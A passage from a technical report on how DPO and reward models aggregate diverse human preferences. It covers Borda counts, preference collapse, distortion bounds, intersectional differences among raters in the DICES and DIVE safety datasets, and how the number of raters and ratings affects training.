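Shirali and colleagues also trained policies in an artificial setting where each prompt and response was one of 40 numbers arranged in a circle. Three types of rater preferred responses at different distances from the prompt. The average reward was highest near the favourites of the two outer types, but DPO concentrated on the responses in between, roughly as the Borda count predicts.

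### The ranking depends on what people compare

Since the Borda count depends on $D$, DPO's ranking can change even if every rater's preferences stay the same. In another of their examples, half the raters give responses X, Y and Z rewards of 6, 1 and 4, and the other half give them 3, 9 and 4. The average rewards are 4.5, 5 and 4, so Y should come first. If Z makes up 2 per cent of the sampled outputs, with X and Y sharing the rest equally, Y has the higher Borda count, by 0.5014 to 0.5005. If Z's share rises to 4 per cent, X has the higher count, by 0.5020 to 0.5018.

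The change happens because X beats Z 57 per cent of the time and Y beats Z only 52 per cent, so every extra comparison with Z helps X. Collecting more data with the same mix of outputs would not fix this. But these differences are very small, and at $\beta=0.1$ they change the odds between X and Y by less than 5 per cent.

A related example from their appendix has a much larger effect. With only X and Y in the data, DPO at $\beta=0.1$ raises the odds of Y over X by about 9 per cent. If we add a third response, which both groups give a reward of 2 and neither ranks first, and sample all three equally, X's Borda count becomes 0.62 and Y's 0.55. Solving the equation above for the implicit rewards then gives a margin of 0.32 in favour of X, which raises the odds of X over Y 24-fold.

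This happens even though a majority agrees with the average reward on every pair. Y narrowly beats X, and both beat the newcomer. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that such cases exist. So when a reward model misranks two outputs, the cause need not be a majority outvoting a minority on that pair.

Shirali and colleagues analysed 1,519 questions from 19 Pew Research Center surveys to see how often real opinions are this sensitive. They estimated each political group's rewards from its answers, then calculated Borda counts under different sampling distributions. Moving away from equal sampling could change the ranking of the answers for 306 questions (20 per cent) and the top choice for 136.

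One question asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. When the four answers were sampled equally, the Borda count put the answer one step above "not at all likely" first, although every political group ranked it second or third. Ranking by average reward put "not at all likely" first, which was also the Republicans' first preference. Moving 20 per cent of the sampling probability between answers was enough to change the Borda winner.

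These figures show that the effect doesn't require contrived rewards, but they don't measure how often it affects chatbots. The respondents described themselves and never compared model outputs. The analysis also gives everyone in a political group the same rewards, so it treats disagreement within a group as random choice. The changes in sampling are not always small. In half of the 306 questions, the ranking changed only after at least 23 per cent of the probability had moved, which is almost the same as removing one of four equally sampled answers.

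### How a small majority takes nearly everything

With only two outputs, sampling doesn't matter, but a small $\beta$ can still magnify a majority. Suppose 60 per cent of raters prefer one of two responses, and the reference model produces both equally often. According to the formula from the start of the report, DPO multiplies the odds of the majority's response by $1.5^{1/\beta}$. The policy gives that response 60 per cent of the time at $\beta=1$, which matches its share of the vote, but 98 per cent of the time at $\beta=0.1$.

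In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao and colleagues (2024) describe a similar outcome, which they call preference collapse, where a policy all but ignores minority preferences. They treat it as the extreme case of a bias in the usual KL penalty. Raheja and Pochhi state that, in the limiting case of no penalty, training leads to a policy that always produces the output with the highest reward. Xiao and colleagues propose a different penalty, meant to make output probabilities match the raters' choice probabilities.

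Matching the 60–40 vote is not obviously better than the policy at $\beta=0.1$, which gives the majority's response more than 98 per cent of the time. If the two groups have firm and opposite preferences, a policy that matches the vote gives a random user the response she prefers 52 per cent of the time, compared with almost 60 per cent at $\beta=0.1$. But the minority gets its preferred response 40 per cent of the time when the policy matches the vote, and less than 2 per cent of the time at $\beta=0.1$. If the same vote came from raters who all mildly preferred one response, giving that response 98 per cent of the time would harm nobody.

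### The worst case for the average user

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) ask how much average utility a training method can lose. They define a method's distortion as the best average utility any permitted policy could reach, divided by the average utility the trained policy reaches, in the population where this ratio is largest. A distortion of 2 means training may miss half of the attainable utility.

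In their model, every rater's utility for an output lies between 0 and 1, and she prefers $x$ to $y$ with probability $\sigma\big(k(u(x)-u(y))\big)$. The number $k$ measures how reliably raters choose the output that they value more. (Gölz and colleagues call it $\beta$, but it describes the raters and has nothing to do with the $\beta$ in DPO.) They prove that if each rater makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

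$$\frac{k}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-k}}{1-e^{-k}}$$

when there are many possible outputs. If raters prefer their best output to their worst 99 per cent of the time, $k$ is about 4.6 and the bound is 2.34.

Suppose, for example, that 19 per cent of raters value one special answer at 1 and all others at 0, while the remaining 81 per cent value the special answer at 0 and each of the others at 0.1. At $k=4.6$, each answer in any pair wins almost exactly half the time, because the few raters who strongly prefer the special answer balance the many who weakly prefer the others. The special answer's average utility is 0.19, more than twice the 0.08 of any other answer, but even unlimited votes of this kind would not identify it.

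The bound is the ratio of two slopes. Near zero, $\sigma$ has slope $1/4$, so weak preferences gain many votes for their size. Its average slope from 0 to $k$ is only $\ell=(\sigma(k)-\tfrac12)/k$, so the strongest preferences gain fewer votes for their size. As $k$ grows, raters choose more predictably and their votes reveal less about how much they care. In the example with X, Y and Z, for instance, DPO with equal sampling ranks X first. If all the raters' reward gaps are halved, so that they choose more randomly, it ranks Y first, as the average reward does.

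An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback achieves the best possible guarantee. Instead of giving each output a score, it looks for a policy whose outputs win at least half of their comparisons against those of any other permitted policy. The proof uses one inequality, which holds for all utilities $u$ and $v$ between 0 and 1:

$$\sigma\big(k(u-v)\big)-\tfrac12\;\le\;k\left(\tfrac14u-\ell v\right)$$

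Let $u$ be a rater's utility for an output from the Nash policy and $v$ her utility for one from the best policy. Because the Nash policy wins at least half the time, the left side is at least zero when averaged over raters and outputs. So a quarter of the Nash policy's average utility is at least $\ell$ times the best policy's. The distortion is therefore at most $1/(4\ell)$, which equals the bound above.

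DPO's guarantee is weaker than Nash learning's. When the penalty doesn't limit the policy and there are three or more outputs, DPO's distortion is always above Nash learning's bound and at most the square of that bound, which is 5.5 at $k=4.6$. For large $k$, DPO's distortion is at least about $k$, twice the figure for Nash learning.

A binding penalty can make matters much worse. Gölz and colleagues prove that DPO's distortion can then grow exponentially with $k$. Their construction can be filled in with numbers for $k=4.6$, using a popular answer, a modest one and a niche one:

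| Answer | Value to 96% of raters | Value to 4% of raters | Average utility | Wins against the popular answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular | 1 | 0 | 0.96 | |
| Modest | 0.22 | 0 | 0.21 | 4.6% |
| Niche | 0 | 1 | 0.04 | 4.9% |

Suppose nearly every comparison in the data includes the popular answer, but the reference model almost never writes it and the penalty keeps it rare. This effectively leaves the policy with the modest and niche answers. DPO mostly produces the niche one, because it does slightly better than the modest one in comparisons with the popular answer. The average utility is about 0.04 when it could have been 0.21, and this time the majority loses. Nash learning would select the modest answer, which about 70 per cent of raters prefer to the niche one in a direct comparison.

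This result holds only when the distribution of compared outputs differs greatly from the reference model's. It therefore matters more for developers who train on comparisons of other models' outputs than for those who sample pairs from the reference model. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad DPO can be when the two distributions are the same. They also show that DPO's distortion has no upper limit if the two outputs in a pair are not drawn independently.

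These are guarantees against the worst population, so a lower bound on distortion doesn't make a method better in every case. The table compares the top-ranked outputs in the earlier examples, with no penalty in the way:

| Example | Average reward | DPO | Nash learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer or joke | Plain answer | Joke | Joke |
| Length of summaries | Short and long | Medium | Medium |
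| X, Y and Z, sampled equally | Y | X | Y |
| X, Y and a response nobody wants most | Y | X | Y |

Nash learning corrects the two rankings that depend on which outputs people compared, but not the other two, where the majority and the average reward disagree.

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, provide a rare measurement of distortion using human ratings. They used people's scores for four coffees to simulate one comparison per person, and set other scores aside to measure utility. Under Nash learning, the group that fared worst relative to its own best option had an average distortion of 1.28, so it got roughly 78 per cent of what that option would have given it, a noticeable but moderate loss. Their own method, which can give different groups different answers, reduced the figure to 1.08. They prove that, with enough comparisons,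 their method's distortion for a group approaches 1 if nearly all its members share a favourite that the policy is free to choose.

### Reward models have the same problem

The older procedure, which trains a separate reward model, would not solve any of this. The Borda result was originally about reward models, and the distortion bounds treat the two methods as equivalent. Both methods fit a single set of Bradley-Terry scores to everyone's votes, so they cap the influence of strong preferences and depend on which outputs people compared. A low $\beta$ also magnifies the majority's preferences in both. Identity policy optimisation, the variant with a squared loss, directly uses the Borda count as its objective.

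Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on a public dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. They tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful response. The model trained only on harmlessness ratings gave the harmful response the higher score for 3.7 per cent of the prompts, compared with 52.4 per cent for the model trained only on helpfulness ratings and 25.1 per cent for the model trained on both. The combined model was trained without information about which question each rater was answering, so it can score a very harmful response higher because it is moderately more helpful.

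In practice, DPO may still rank outputs less accurately than a reward model trained on the same votes. Shirali and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on chatbot responses judged by simulated raters who preferred long, short or medium texts. The reward model agreed with the raters' average reward on 89.6 per cent of test pairs, while DPO's implicit reward agreed on 67.4 per cent. In theory both should have learned the same order, so most of this gap probably comes from how well each method learns from limited data rather than how it combines preferences.

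Public leaderboards can have the same problem. Gölz and colleagues point out that Chatbot Arena fits the same kind of scores to votes from people with very different tasks. Its top-ranked chatbot could therefore be less useful to the average user than a lower-ranked one. Chatbot Arena also shows new and highly ranked chatbots more often, which could affect the order.

### Should a strong preference count for more?

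The case for the average reward is easiest to accept when one group has much more at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises high-school students on applying to college. Most of its users come from wealthier families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, US aid for low-income students. Training on their votes makes the chatbot mention the grant less often. The majority has a few lines less to read, but poorer students may not learn how they could afford college.

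In other cases, limiting the influence of strong preferences is an advantage. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. A Borda count, like an election, gives people with extreme preferences and people with mild ones nearly the same influence. An output that loses to every alternative also cannot come first, because its Borda count is below one half and the average across outputs is exactly one half.

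Borda counts also tend to penalise divisive outputs. In a synthetic test by Siththaranjan and colleagues, some outputs were worth about 0.8 to everybody, and others were worth about 1.6 to half the raters and nothing to the rest. Both kinds have the same average reward, but the Borda count is about 0.9 for the outputs everybody likes and 0.45 for the divisive ones. Many people would consider that the right order for a sign in a public square.

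The choice between the two methods often makes no difference. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that both methods rank outputs identically if individual raters' deviations from the average behave like the same random noise for every output. This condition might hold when raters differ in care or mood, but it doesn't hold for the joke, where nearly all the disagreement concerns one output.

The main objection to the average reward is that it requires a common unit for different people's feelings. In the summary example, types A and B have a reward range of 4 and type C has a range of 1. If we rescale each type's rewards to run from 0 to 1, so that everyone's favourite counts equally, medium summaries average 0.50 and short and long ones average 0.33, so medium wins under the average reward as well. Whether DPO's result is a mistake therefore depends on whether types A and B really care four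 times as much as type C.

We can't use the Bradley-Terry model to decide whose preferences should win, because it infers the size of a reward gap from how consistently a person chooses. A reward gap of 4 means she picks the same output 98 per cent of the time. She may care a great deal about the choice, or she may be a careful rater with a firm but trivial preference. A tired rater who cares deeply but chooses inconsistently would appear to have small reward gaps. Gölz and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming the same $k$ for everybody, which amounts to assuming that equally consistent choices reveal equally strong preferences.

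Shirali and colleagues' proof that only a weighted sum of rewards gives a well-defined ranking doesn't settle the question either, because it allows for an unknown zero point on each type's scale but takes the unit as given. They acknowledge that the choice of aggregation is a social and policy question, that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight, and that people may not always have a reward function. Others would rather protect whoever is worst off. In the summary example, that would also favour medium summaries, the only length that gives every type a reward of at least 1.

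Asking people how much they care would supply some of the missing information, but it also gives them a reason to exaggerate. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that raters may also gain by misreporting their preferences under a Borda count, for instance by voting against a strong rival of their favourite whenever that rival appears. But raters who can only vote have less room to exaggerate than raters who also report how strongly they feel.

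In the Pell Grant case, losing the chance to go to college is plainly worse than reading an irrelevant paragraph, so developers can compare the two harms without an exact common unit. But they have to learn which harm is worse from how the information affects students, because the votes record only which answer each student preferred.

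## What do averages hide about people with overlapping identities?

In the Pell Grant and summary examples, we knew which rater belonged to which type. Real datasets record attributes such as gender, age or ethnicity, and researchers usually compare raters on one attribute at a time, as Ali and colleagues did with women and men. Such comparisons can miss people whose views depend on two attributes together.

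The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw called this kind of overlap intersectionality. *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* (Crenshaw, 1989) describes a lawsuit by five Black women against General Motors. The company had hired no Black women before 1964, and every Black woman hired after 1970 lost her job in a layoff based on seniority. The court saw no sex discrimination, because General Motors had hired white women before 1964. It dismissed the race claim, suggested joining it to another case, and refused to consider race and sex together. Crenshaw argues that the intersectional experience is "greater than the sum of racism and sexism".

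Her argument is about law and power, but it contains a claim that we can test with numbers. Let $m_{11}$ be the average rating from people with both attributes, $m_{10}$ and $m_{01}$ the averages from people with only the first or only the second, and $m_{00}$ the average from people with neither. The interaction is

$$I=(m_{11}-m_{01})-(m_{10}-m_{00})$$

$I$ is the effect of the first attribute among people who have the second, minus its effect among people who don't. If the effects of the two attributes add together, $I$ is zero.

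Here is an invented example with four groups of equal size. The figures are the shares who prefer an enclosed garden to an open lawn:

| | Women | Men | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 30% | 70% | 50% |
| 40 and over | 70% | 30% | 50% |
| Average | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Women and men have the same average, and so do younger and older people, but the interaction between gender and age is 80 percentage points. With all the labels in one training set, DPO's ideal reward margin is zero. Separate training sets for the four groups would each give a margin of 0.85, favouring the garden in two groups and the lawn in the other two. Adding more raters in the same proportions would leave the overall margin at zero.

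Whether two attributes interact can depend on the scale used to measure their effects. Suppose 10 per cent of people with neither attribute prefer an output, and 20 per cent of people with only one of them do. If the effects add up in percentage points, 30 per cent of people with both should prefer it. If they add up in log-odds, the scale of DPO's rewards, the figure is 36 per cent. A group at 36 per cent therefore shows an interaction in percentage points but not in log-odds.

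### One rater per group

Crenshaw's second case is about sample size. A Black woman named Moore sued Hughes Helicopters over promotions, and the court let her use only statistics on Black women. The court observed that promoting two of them to supervisor would have given Black women their expected share. Crenshaw writes that with numbers that small, Moore could not have shown discrimination even if she had proved there were qualified candidates.

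Rating panels have the same difficulty. Four yes-or-no attributes make 16 groups, so a panel of 18 raters has about one per group. If the raters fall into the groups at random, about five groups will be empty and six will have one person. When the only rater in a group disagrees with everyone else, we can't tell whether others in her group would agree with her or whether her taste is unusual.

Asking her to rate more outputs doesn't help. If a group has $n$ raters who each give $m$ ratings, the error in its average has a variance of

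$$\frac{\sigma_u^2}{n}+\frac{\sigma_e^2}{nm}$$

where $\sigma_u^2$ is the variance between people in the same group and $\sigma_e^2$ is the variance between one person's ratings. More ratings per person shrink only the second term.

Multilevel models offer a partial remedy by letting small groups borrow information from the rest. The model first predicts a group's average, $\hat\mu_g$, from its single attributes. It then combines this prediction with the average $\bar y_g$ that the group's own raters gave:

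$$\hat\theta_g=\lambda_g\,\bar y_g+(1-\lambda_g)\,\hat\mu_g,\qquad \lambda_g=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma_u^2/n_g}$$

Here $\tau$ measures how far groups typically differ from the prediction, and the formula assumes many ratings per person. If $\tau$ is 0.3 and $\sigma_u$ is 0.8, a group with one rater gets 12 per cent of its estimate from its own data. The share rises to 58 per cent with ten raters and 93 per cent with 100.

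This prevents many false alarms, but it assumes that all the groups' departures come from one bell curve and that the raters fairly represent their groups. A small group with exceptional needs will look more ordinary than it is, and Crenshaw was concerned about this kind of group.

### Chatbot conversations

In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) collected safety ratings of conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. For one part of the dataset, they recruited 123 raters in the United States and kept 104 after removing careless ones. Every rater judged all 350 conversations, so differences between groups' ratings can't come from having read different conversations.

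The raters were meant to form 12 equal groups, based on three age bands and four ethnic categories. The final pool had 49 people from Generation Z but only 27 from Generation X or older. It also included 13 multiracial raters, who fitted none of the four categories. Splitting the other 91 by age, ethnicity and gender leaves an average of about four people per group.

*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) includes a conversation in which a user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully agrees to wait. Of the 104 raters, 61 called this unsafe, including 70 per cent of the 23 Black raters and 36 per cent of the 25 White raters. The conversation was chosen as an illustration, so the gap between these two groups is probably larger than usual.

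They fitted multilevel models to both parts of DICES, which together have 252 raters and 1,340 conversations. The models include a personal tendency for each rater and a level of risk for each conversation, so that one strict person doesn't count as many independent judgements. They compared a model that adds up the separate effects of raters' attributes with one that lets ethnicity interact with gender, age, education and the phase of data collection.

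The table converts the second model's estimates into percentages, for a conversation that a typical White man would call unsafe 10 per cent of the time:

| Group | Without the interaction | With the interaction |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 10% | 10% |
| White women | 15% | 15% |
| South Asian men | 15% | 15% |
| South Asian women | 21% | 36% |
| East Asian men | 8% | 8% |
| East Asian women | 12% | 3% |

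If a dataset recorded only "Asian women", the 36 and 3 per cent would average to about 20 per cent, close to the figure for White women.

The evidence is stronger for East Asian women, for whom the model's estimated probability of a negative interaction is 98.6 per cent. For South Asian women, the probability of a positive interaction is 93.6 per cent, and the 95 per cent interval includes zero. The model has no term for country, and some raters were in India, so the South Asian figures may partly reflect where raters live.

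(The paper reports that East Asian women were 53.5 per cent less likely than White men to say "unsafe". That figure comes from the interaction term alone, which is only part of the difference between the two groups. The tables also call the estimates odds ratios, although the researchers fitted a probit model, which doesn't produce them.)

In Homan and colleagues' model without interactions, South Asian raters were clearly more likely than White raters to say "unsafe", and East Asian raters were clearly less likely. This contradicts their conclusion that ethnicity affects ratings only in combination with other factors. Once a model includes interactions, its coefficient for ethnicity applies only to raters in the baseline categories of the other factors, such as men, so a small coefficient doesn't mean that ethnicity has no effect by itself.

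Most of the variation between people remains within groups. Adding the interactions reduced the standard deviation between raters only from about 0.90 to 0.81 on the model's scale. For the conversation in the table, a White man one standard deviation stricter than typical would say "unsafe" 32 per cent of the time, while a White man one standard deviation more lenient would say it 2 per cent of the time. This 30-point gap is almost as wide as the gap between South Asian and East Asian women. Homan and colleagues also acknowledge that the interactions barely improved the model's predictions.

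Their model pools information about raters and conversations, but it gives each combination of attributes its own coefficient and pulls it only weakly towards zero. The estimates for rare groups are therefore very uncertain. The researchers call it striking that, among the dataset's ten Indigenous raters, those without a college education said "unsafe" more often. The estimated interaction is 3.1, where 1 means no interaction, but the 95 per cent interval runs from 0.8 to 15.7.

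### Generated images

In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) designed their dataset, DIVE, around intersectional groups. They crossed two genders, three age bands and five ethnic categories to get 30 groups, and recruited 23 to 25 people for each. The 637 raters who remained after quality checks used a five-point scale to judge how harmful 1,000 generated images were, given the prompts.

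Differences on single attributes were small. A randomly drawn rating from a woman is higher than one from a man with a probability of 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no difference. The figure is 0.57 for Black and White raters and 0.503 for the youngest and oldest age bands.

To study overlapping identities, Rastogi and colleagues divided the agreement within each group by the group's agreement with outsiders. A ratio above 1 means that members agree more with each other than with outsiders. The ratio was 1.12 for Black raters as a whole and 1.04 for raters aged 18 to 27, but 1.38 for Black raters aged 18 to 27. It was 1.29 for Black raters aged 28 to 43 and only 1.06 for those aged 44 and over.

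The researchers also claim, less convincingly, that intersectional groups are generally more cohesive. The 15 combinations of age and ethnicity had an average ratio of 1.05, compared with 1.04 for the five ethnic categories alone. Of the 31 two-attribute groups in their tables, only the results for the two younger Black groups remain statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. East Asian and Latinx raters aged 44 and over had ratios of 0.83, so each group agreed less internally than with outsiders. The researchers also make the claim for groups defined by all three attributes, but their tables include no such groups.

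Agreement within a group also doesn't necessarily indicate an interaction between identities, because the separate effects of two identities can add up to produce it. A group with an unusual average may still be divided. Even among young Black raters, agreement was only 0.33, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Small differences in averages can change decisions about particular images. In simulations, Rastogi and colleagues repeatedly drew five ratings from one ethnic group and five from everyone else. They looked for images that the group would usually flag as unsafe and the others would usually pass. For Black, Latinx and South Asian raters, they found between 24 and 28 such images per group, or about 6 per cent of the 450 chosen for possible bias. The share would probably be lower among ordinary images, because the researchers had selected ones that divided safety experts.

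DIVE lets us compare groups across its whole collection, but not on a single image. Each person rated about 50 images, so a typical image has one rating from each of the 30 groups. For young Latinx women, that means we have only one woman's opinion of the picture.

### Larger pools and DPO

PRISM, a dataset of conversations with language models, has more than 1,500 raters and records their demographics and values. Community Alignment collects preferences across several languages and cultures. Both contain the comparisons that DPO needs and can show differences between groups defined by a single attribute that a smaller panel would miss.

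A larger sample helps less with rare combinations of attributes. If one person in ten has a disability, one in twenty belongs to a particular ethnic minority, and the two are unrelated, a random sample of 1,500 will contain about seven or eight people with both. Dividing those people by age and gender again leaves one rater per group.

In *MixDPO*, Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026) trained language models with DPO on PRISM and the English part of Community Alignment, then measured how much more probable each model made the response that a rater preferred. Raters from education groups with fewer comparisons tended to get lower scores than the overall average, which gives most weight to the largest groups.

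That pattern fits the worry that DPO serves small groups worse, but it doesn't show that training caused the gap. The score uses the policy's probabilities without subtracting the reference model's, so the gap may have existed before training. The researchers also tested on only 425 comparisons per dataset, which would be about 14 for each of the 30 intersectional groups if spread evenly. They reported results only for single attributes and types of conversation.

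MixDPO replaces the fixed $\beta$ in the loss with a distribution of positive values, so that preferences can vary in strength. On PRISM, it raised the average across groups while the overall average stayed about the same. But a positive $\beta$ can't reverse a preference, so MixDPO would not help when groups want opposite things, as with the garden and the lawn.

None of these studies trained separate DPO models on the ratings of intersectional groups. Imai and colleagues trained each model on everybody's labels, and Ali and colleagues trained separate models for groups defined by one attribute. DICES and DIVE can't be used directly to train such models, because DPO needs pairs and their raters judged only one reply per conversation or one image per prompt. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation could use these ratings because it learns from individual judgements.

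### Do demographic labels stereotype people?

These group differences are small, so critics have reason to distrust demographic labels. If a Black rater's score exceeds a White rater's with a probability of only 0.57, ethnicity is a weak predictor of what a given person will find harmful. A system that assumed people were typical of their demographic group would often be wrong.

The categories themselves can be crude. DIVE's "East Asian" group includes Middle Eastern raters, and its "South Asian" group includes Southeast Asian ones, which may partly explain why some of these groups show little cohesion. Homan and colleagues concede that their Indigenous category combines people with very different languages and cultures. Rastogi and colleagues suggest that future work should also consider people's values and how they describe themselves.

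They also asked a small language model to rate the images as a member of each group would. The correlation between its ratings and the group's real ratings rose from 0.02 to 0.23 when the prompt named the group. However, the prompts that named a group also explained that 0 meant safe and 4 meant very unsafe, and the other prompt didn't. The improvement may have come from this explanation rather than from useful information in the group labels.

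The argument for keeping demographic labels is that they help detect harm to a group, which is much easier than predicting an individual's views. Without recorded ethnicity, the ratings of the lynching conversation would show that 61 of 104 people called it unsafe, but not that Black raters objected about twice as often as White raters. Xu and colleagues add that labels let researchers correct for a panel that doesn't match the population by giving more weight to underrepresented groups. They cite an analysis that found developers of major models had almost entirely stopped reporting raters' backgrounds after 2022.

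Asking raters to consider other people could reduce the need for labels, and DIVE provides a partial test. On a scale from 0 to 4, White raters gave the images an average of 0.77 for harm to themselves and 1.15 for harm to others, while Black raters gave an average of 1.20 for harm to themselves. White raters therefore seem to have known that others would find the images more harmful, but the similar averages don't show that they knew which images Black raters would find harmful.

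Labels are therefore better suited to checking a model for harm to groups than to deciding what one user wants. But detailed labels can identify people in the smallest groups. To keep four Middle Eastern or North African raters anonymous, Homan and colleagues placed them in an "Other" category with three people who had chosen "Other" or declined to answer. We therefore can't tell from the category's results whether those four saw a risk that the remaining raters missed.

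## How much do more ratings help?

Whether a larger dataset helps depends on whether it adds raters or only more ratings from the same raters. Homan and colleagues had four Middle Eastern and North African raters, too few to report that group's ratings without identifying anyone. They needed more raters from the group, because more ratings from the same four would not have made them harder to identify.

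| What developers add | Error this reduces | Error this leaves |
|---|---|---|
| New pairs | Bad guesses about prompts and outputs unlike any in the data | A panel with unusual tastes |
| More ratings of each pair by the same panel | Chance in the panel's vote on that pair | Bad guesses about other pairs, and a panel with unusual tastes |
| New raters | Chance in who sits on the panel | Bad guesses about other pairs |

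The number of raters can easily be a dataset's weakest point. Mushkani and colleagues collected 35,510 usable comparisons in Montreal, but from only 18 people. Suppose every resident of the city has a firm preference between enclosed gardens and open lawns, and the city is evenly split. Even a random panel of 18 would estimate the share who prefer gardens with a margin of error of about 23 percentage points, however many pairs each person rated. If 35,510 different people had each rated one pair, the margin would be about half a point.

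Most preferences are less firm than that. Survey statisticians convert $N$ ratings into an equivalent number of independent ones:

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Here $m$ is the number of ratings per person, and $\rho$ is the correlation between two answers by the same person to the same kind of question. If $\rho$ is a modest 0.1, the 35,510 ratings are worth about 179 independent ones. Doubling the number of ratings from the same 18 people would raise this to just under 180, but doubling the number of people would double it. On questions where people hardly differ, $\rho$ is close to zero and using a small panel does little harm.

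### How many ratings settle a preference?

Suppose we want to know whether people really prefer output A to output B, and we count only decisive ratings, those that favour one side. If people were evenly split, the share choosing A among $n$ independent ratings would have a standard error of $0.5/\sqrt{n}$. A true share $p$ stands out from an even split at the 95 per cent level when it lies 1.96 standard errors away, so

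$$n=\left(\frac{1.96\times 0.5}{p-0.5}\right)^2\approx\frac{0.96}{(p-0.5)^2}$$

| Share preferring A | Decisive ratings needed | Ratings to collect if half are neutral and discarded | Decisive ratings for an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 16 | 32 | 29 |
| 60% | 97 | 194 | 194 |
| 55% | 385 | 770 | 783 |
| 52% | 2,401 | 4,802 | 4,904 |

The last column is there because a sample of the minimum size detects the preference only about half the time. In the other half, chance makes the observed gap smaller than the true one.

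DPO's target depends on how far ahead an output is, as well as which output is ahead. If 12 of 16 raters choose A, the true share who prefer A could plausibly be anything from 50.5 to 90 per cent. At $\beta=0.1$, the ideal change in odds is then between 1.2-fold and nearly 3 billion-fold. If 300 of 400 choose A, the range is narrower but still wide, from about 6,200-fold to 560,000-fold.

Training doesn't require 16 ratings of every pair. If 16 pairs all differ in the same way, say by a bench, one rating of each gives about as much information about benches as 16 ratings of a single pair, and also covers 16 different squares. On a fixed budget, it is usually better for training to collect ratings of new pairs than to repeat old ones. But with only one rating per pair, nobody can tell which pairs people disagree about. The Montreal images came in sets of four per prompt, which allows about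 20,000 pairs, so there were on average fewer than two ratings per possible pair.

### Did volume improve the Montreal model?

Mushkani and colleagues found that training improved their image generator more on comfort and invitingness, which had more ratings, than on inclusivity and diversity, and they suggest that more data may improve the model further. That may be true, but they did not vary the amount of data for any one criterion, and the six criteria they compared also differ in other ways. With only six criteria, a rank correlation between the number of ratings and the size of the improvement would have to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant.

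The most obvious other difference between the criteria is how easy they are to judge. Each criterion had the same chance of appearing on the form, but residents found inclusivity more subjective and gave it fewer decisive ratings. They would also give it fewer decisive ratings when comparing the trained model with the original, whatever the model had learned. Suppose that on two criteria, people with a preference favour the trained model 70 per cent of the time. If 30 per cent of ratings are neutral on the first criterion and 60 per cent on the second, and neutral ratings count as zero, the average preferences on a scale from −1 to 1 are 0.28 and 0.16. The first criterion would seem to have improved more, even though the only difference is that people found it easier to judge.

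The effect of having more ratings for a criterion is also hard to separate from that criterion's influence on the labels, because one model learned from all six criteria. The majority vote excluded neutral ratings, so a criterion with more non-neutral ratings determined more of the labels. That influence is relative to the other criteria, so doubling the whole dataset would not change it.

The researchers trained some models on smaller subsets, such as the ratings for a single criterion. Comparing these with the model trained on the full dataset doesn't show how much more ratings help either, because the amount of training changed along with the amount of data. The subset models trained for 500 steps and the full-dataset model for 1,500. At 64 pairs per step, that is 32,000 pairs against 96,000, counting repeats.

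To test this directly, the researchers could train separate models on random samples of 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 decisive ratings for one criterion, such as comfort, keeping the number of steps and $\beta$ the same. They could then repeat this for inclusivity at as many of these sizes as its ratings allow. Comfort's advantage should disappear when both criteria have 1,000 ratings if the number of ratings explains the original pattern, but should remain at every size if visibility explains it.

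With training fixed at 500 steps, a model sees each of 1,000 pairs 32 times but each of 8,000 pairs only four times, so it is more likely to memorise the smaller samples. Saving the model at several points during training would show whether its performance peaked early. The test should also include several random samples of each size, and one version that removes whole raters instead of single ratings.

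Distinguishing a model that wins 70 per cent of decisive votes from one that wins 60 per cent takes about 360 decisive votes for each model, or 720 ratings if half are neutral. Eight models would need more than twice the 2,200 ratings that Mushkani and colleagues used to compare the trained generator with the original one.

### What happens when datasets grow

Researchers who vary the size of DPO datasets usually add pairs labelled by a language model or reward model. The clearest results come from *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes how the Allen Institute for AI trained a family of open language models. Adding pairs with new prompts improved scores on several benchmarks, and the final 8-billion-parameter model used more than 270,000 pairs.

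The institute's researchers also enlarged UltraFeedback from 64,000 pairs to 180,000 and then 383,000 by pairing the four existing responses to each prompt in more ways. Training on the largest set gave no better results on average than training on the smallest, and results on three benchmarks got slightly worse. GPT-4 had already scored all four responses, so the larger sets added no new ratings.

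*Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (2025) also found that adding more pairs made little difference. Models trained with DPO on 5,000, 15,000 and 20,000 pairs scored 80.6, 80.9 and 80.3 per cent on satisfying the constraints in their instructions. The researchers obtained the extra pairs by sampling more responses, and concluded that DPO already had enough data.

*An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that, in a sonnet-writing test, DPO on just 65 pairs raised the model's score for overlap with reference texts by only 0.28 points, from 41.46. With 325 pairs from the same 65 prompts, the best version was the one from before DPO began. Differences this small may be due to chance, but using five times as many pairs did not produce a large gain.

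None of these experiments tested the effect of collecting more ratings per output or using more raters. Ali and colleagues' study comes closest. Toxicity fell further when about three people scored each response than when one person did, but the number of training examples also changed.

### Which pairs are worth rating?

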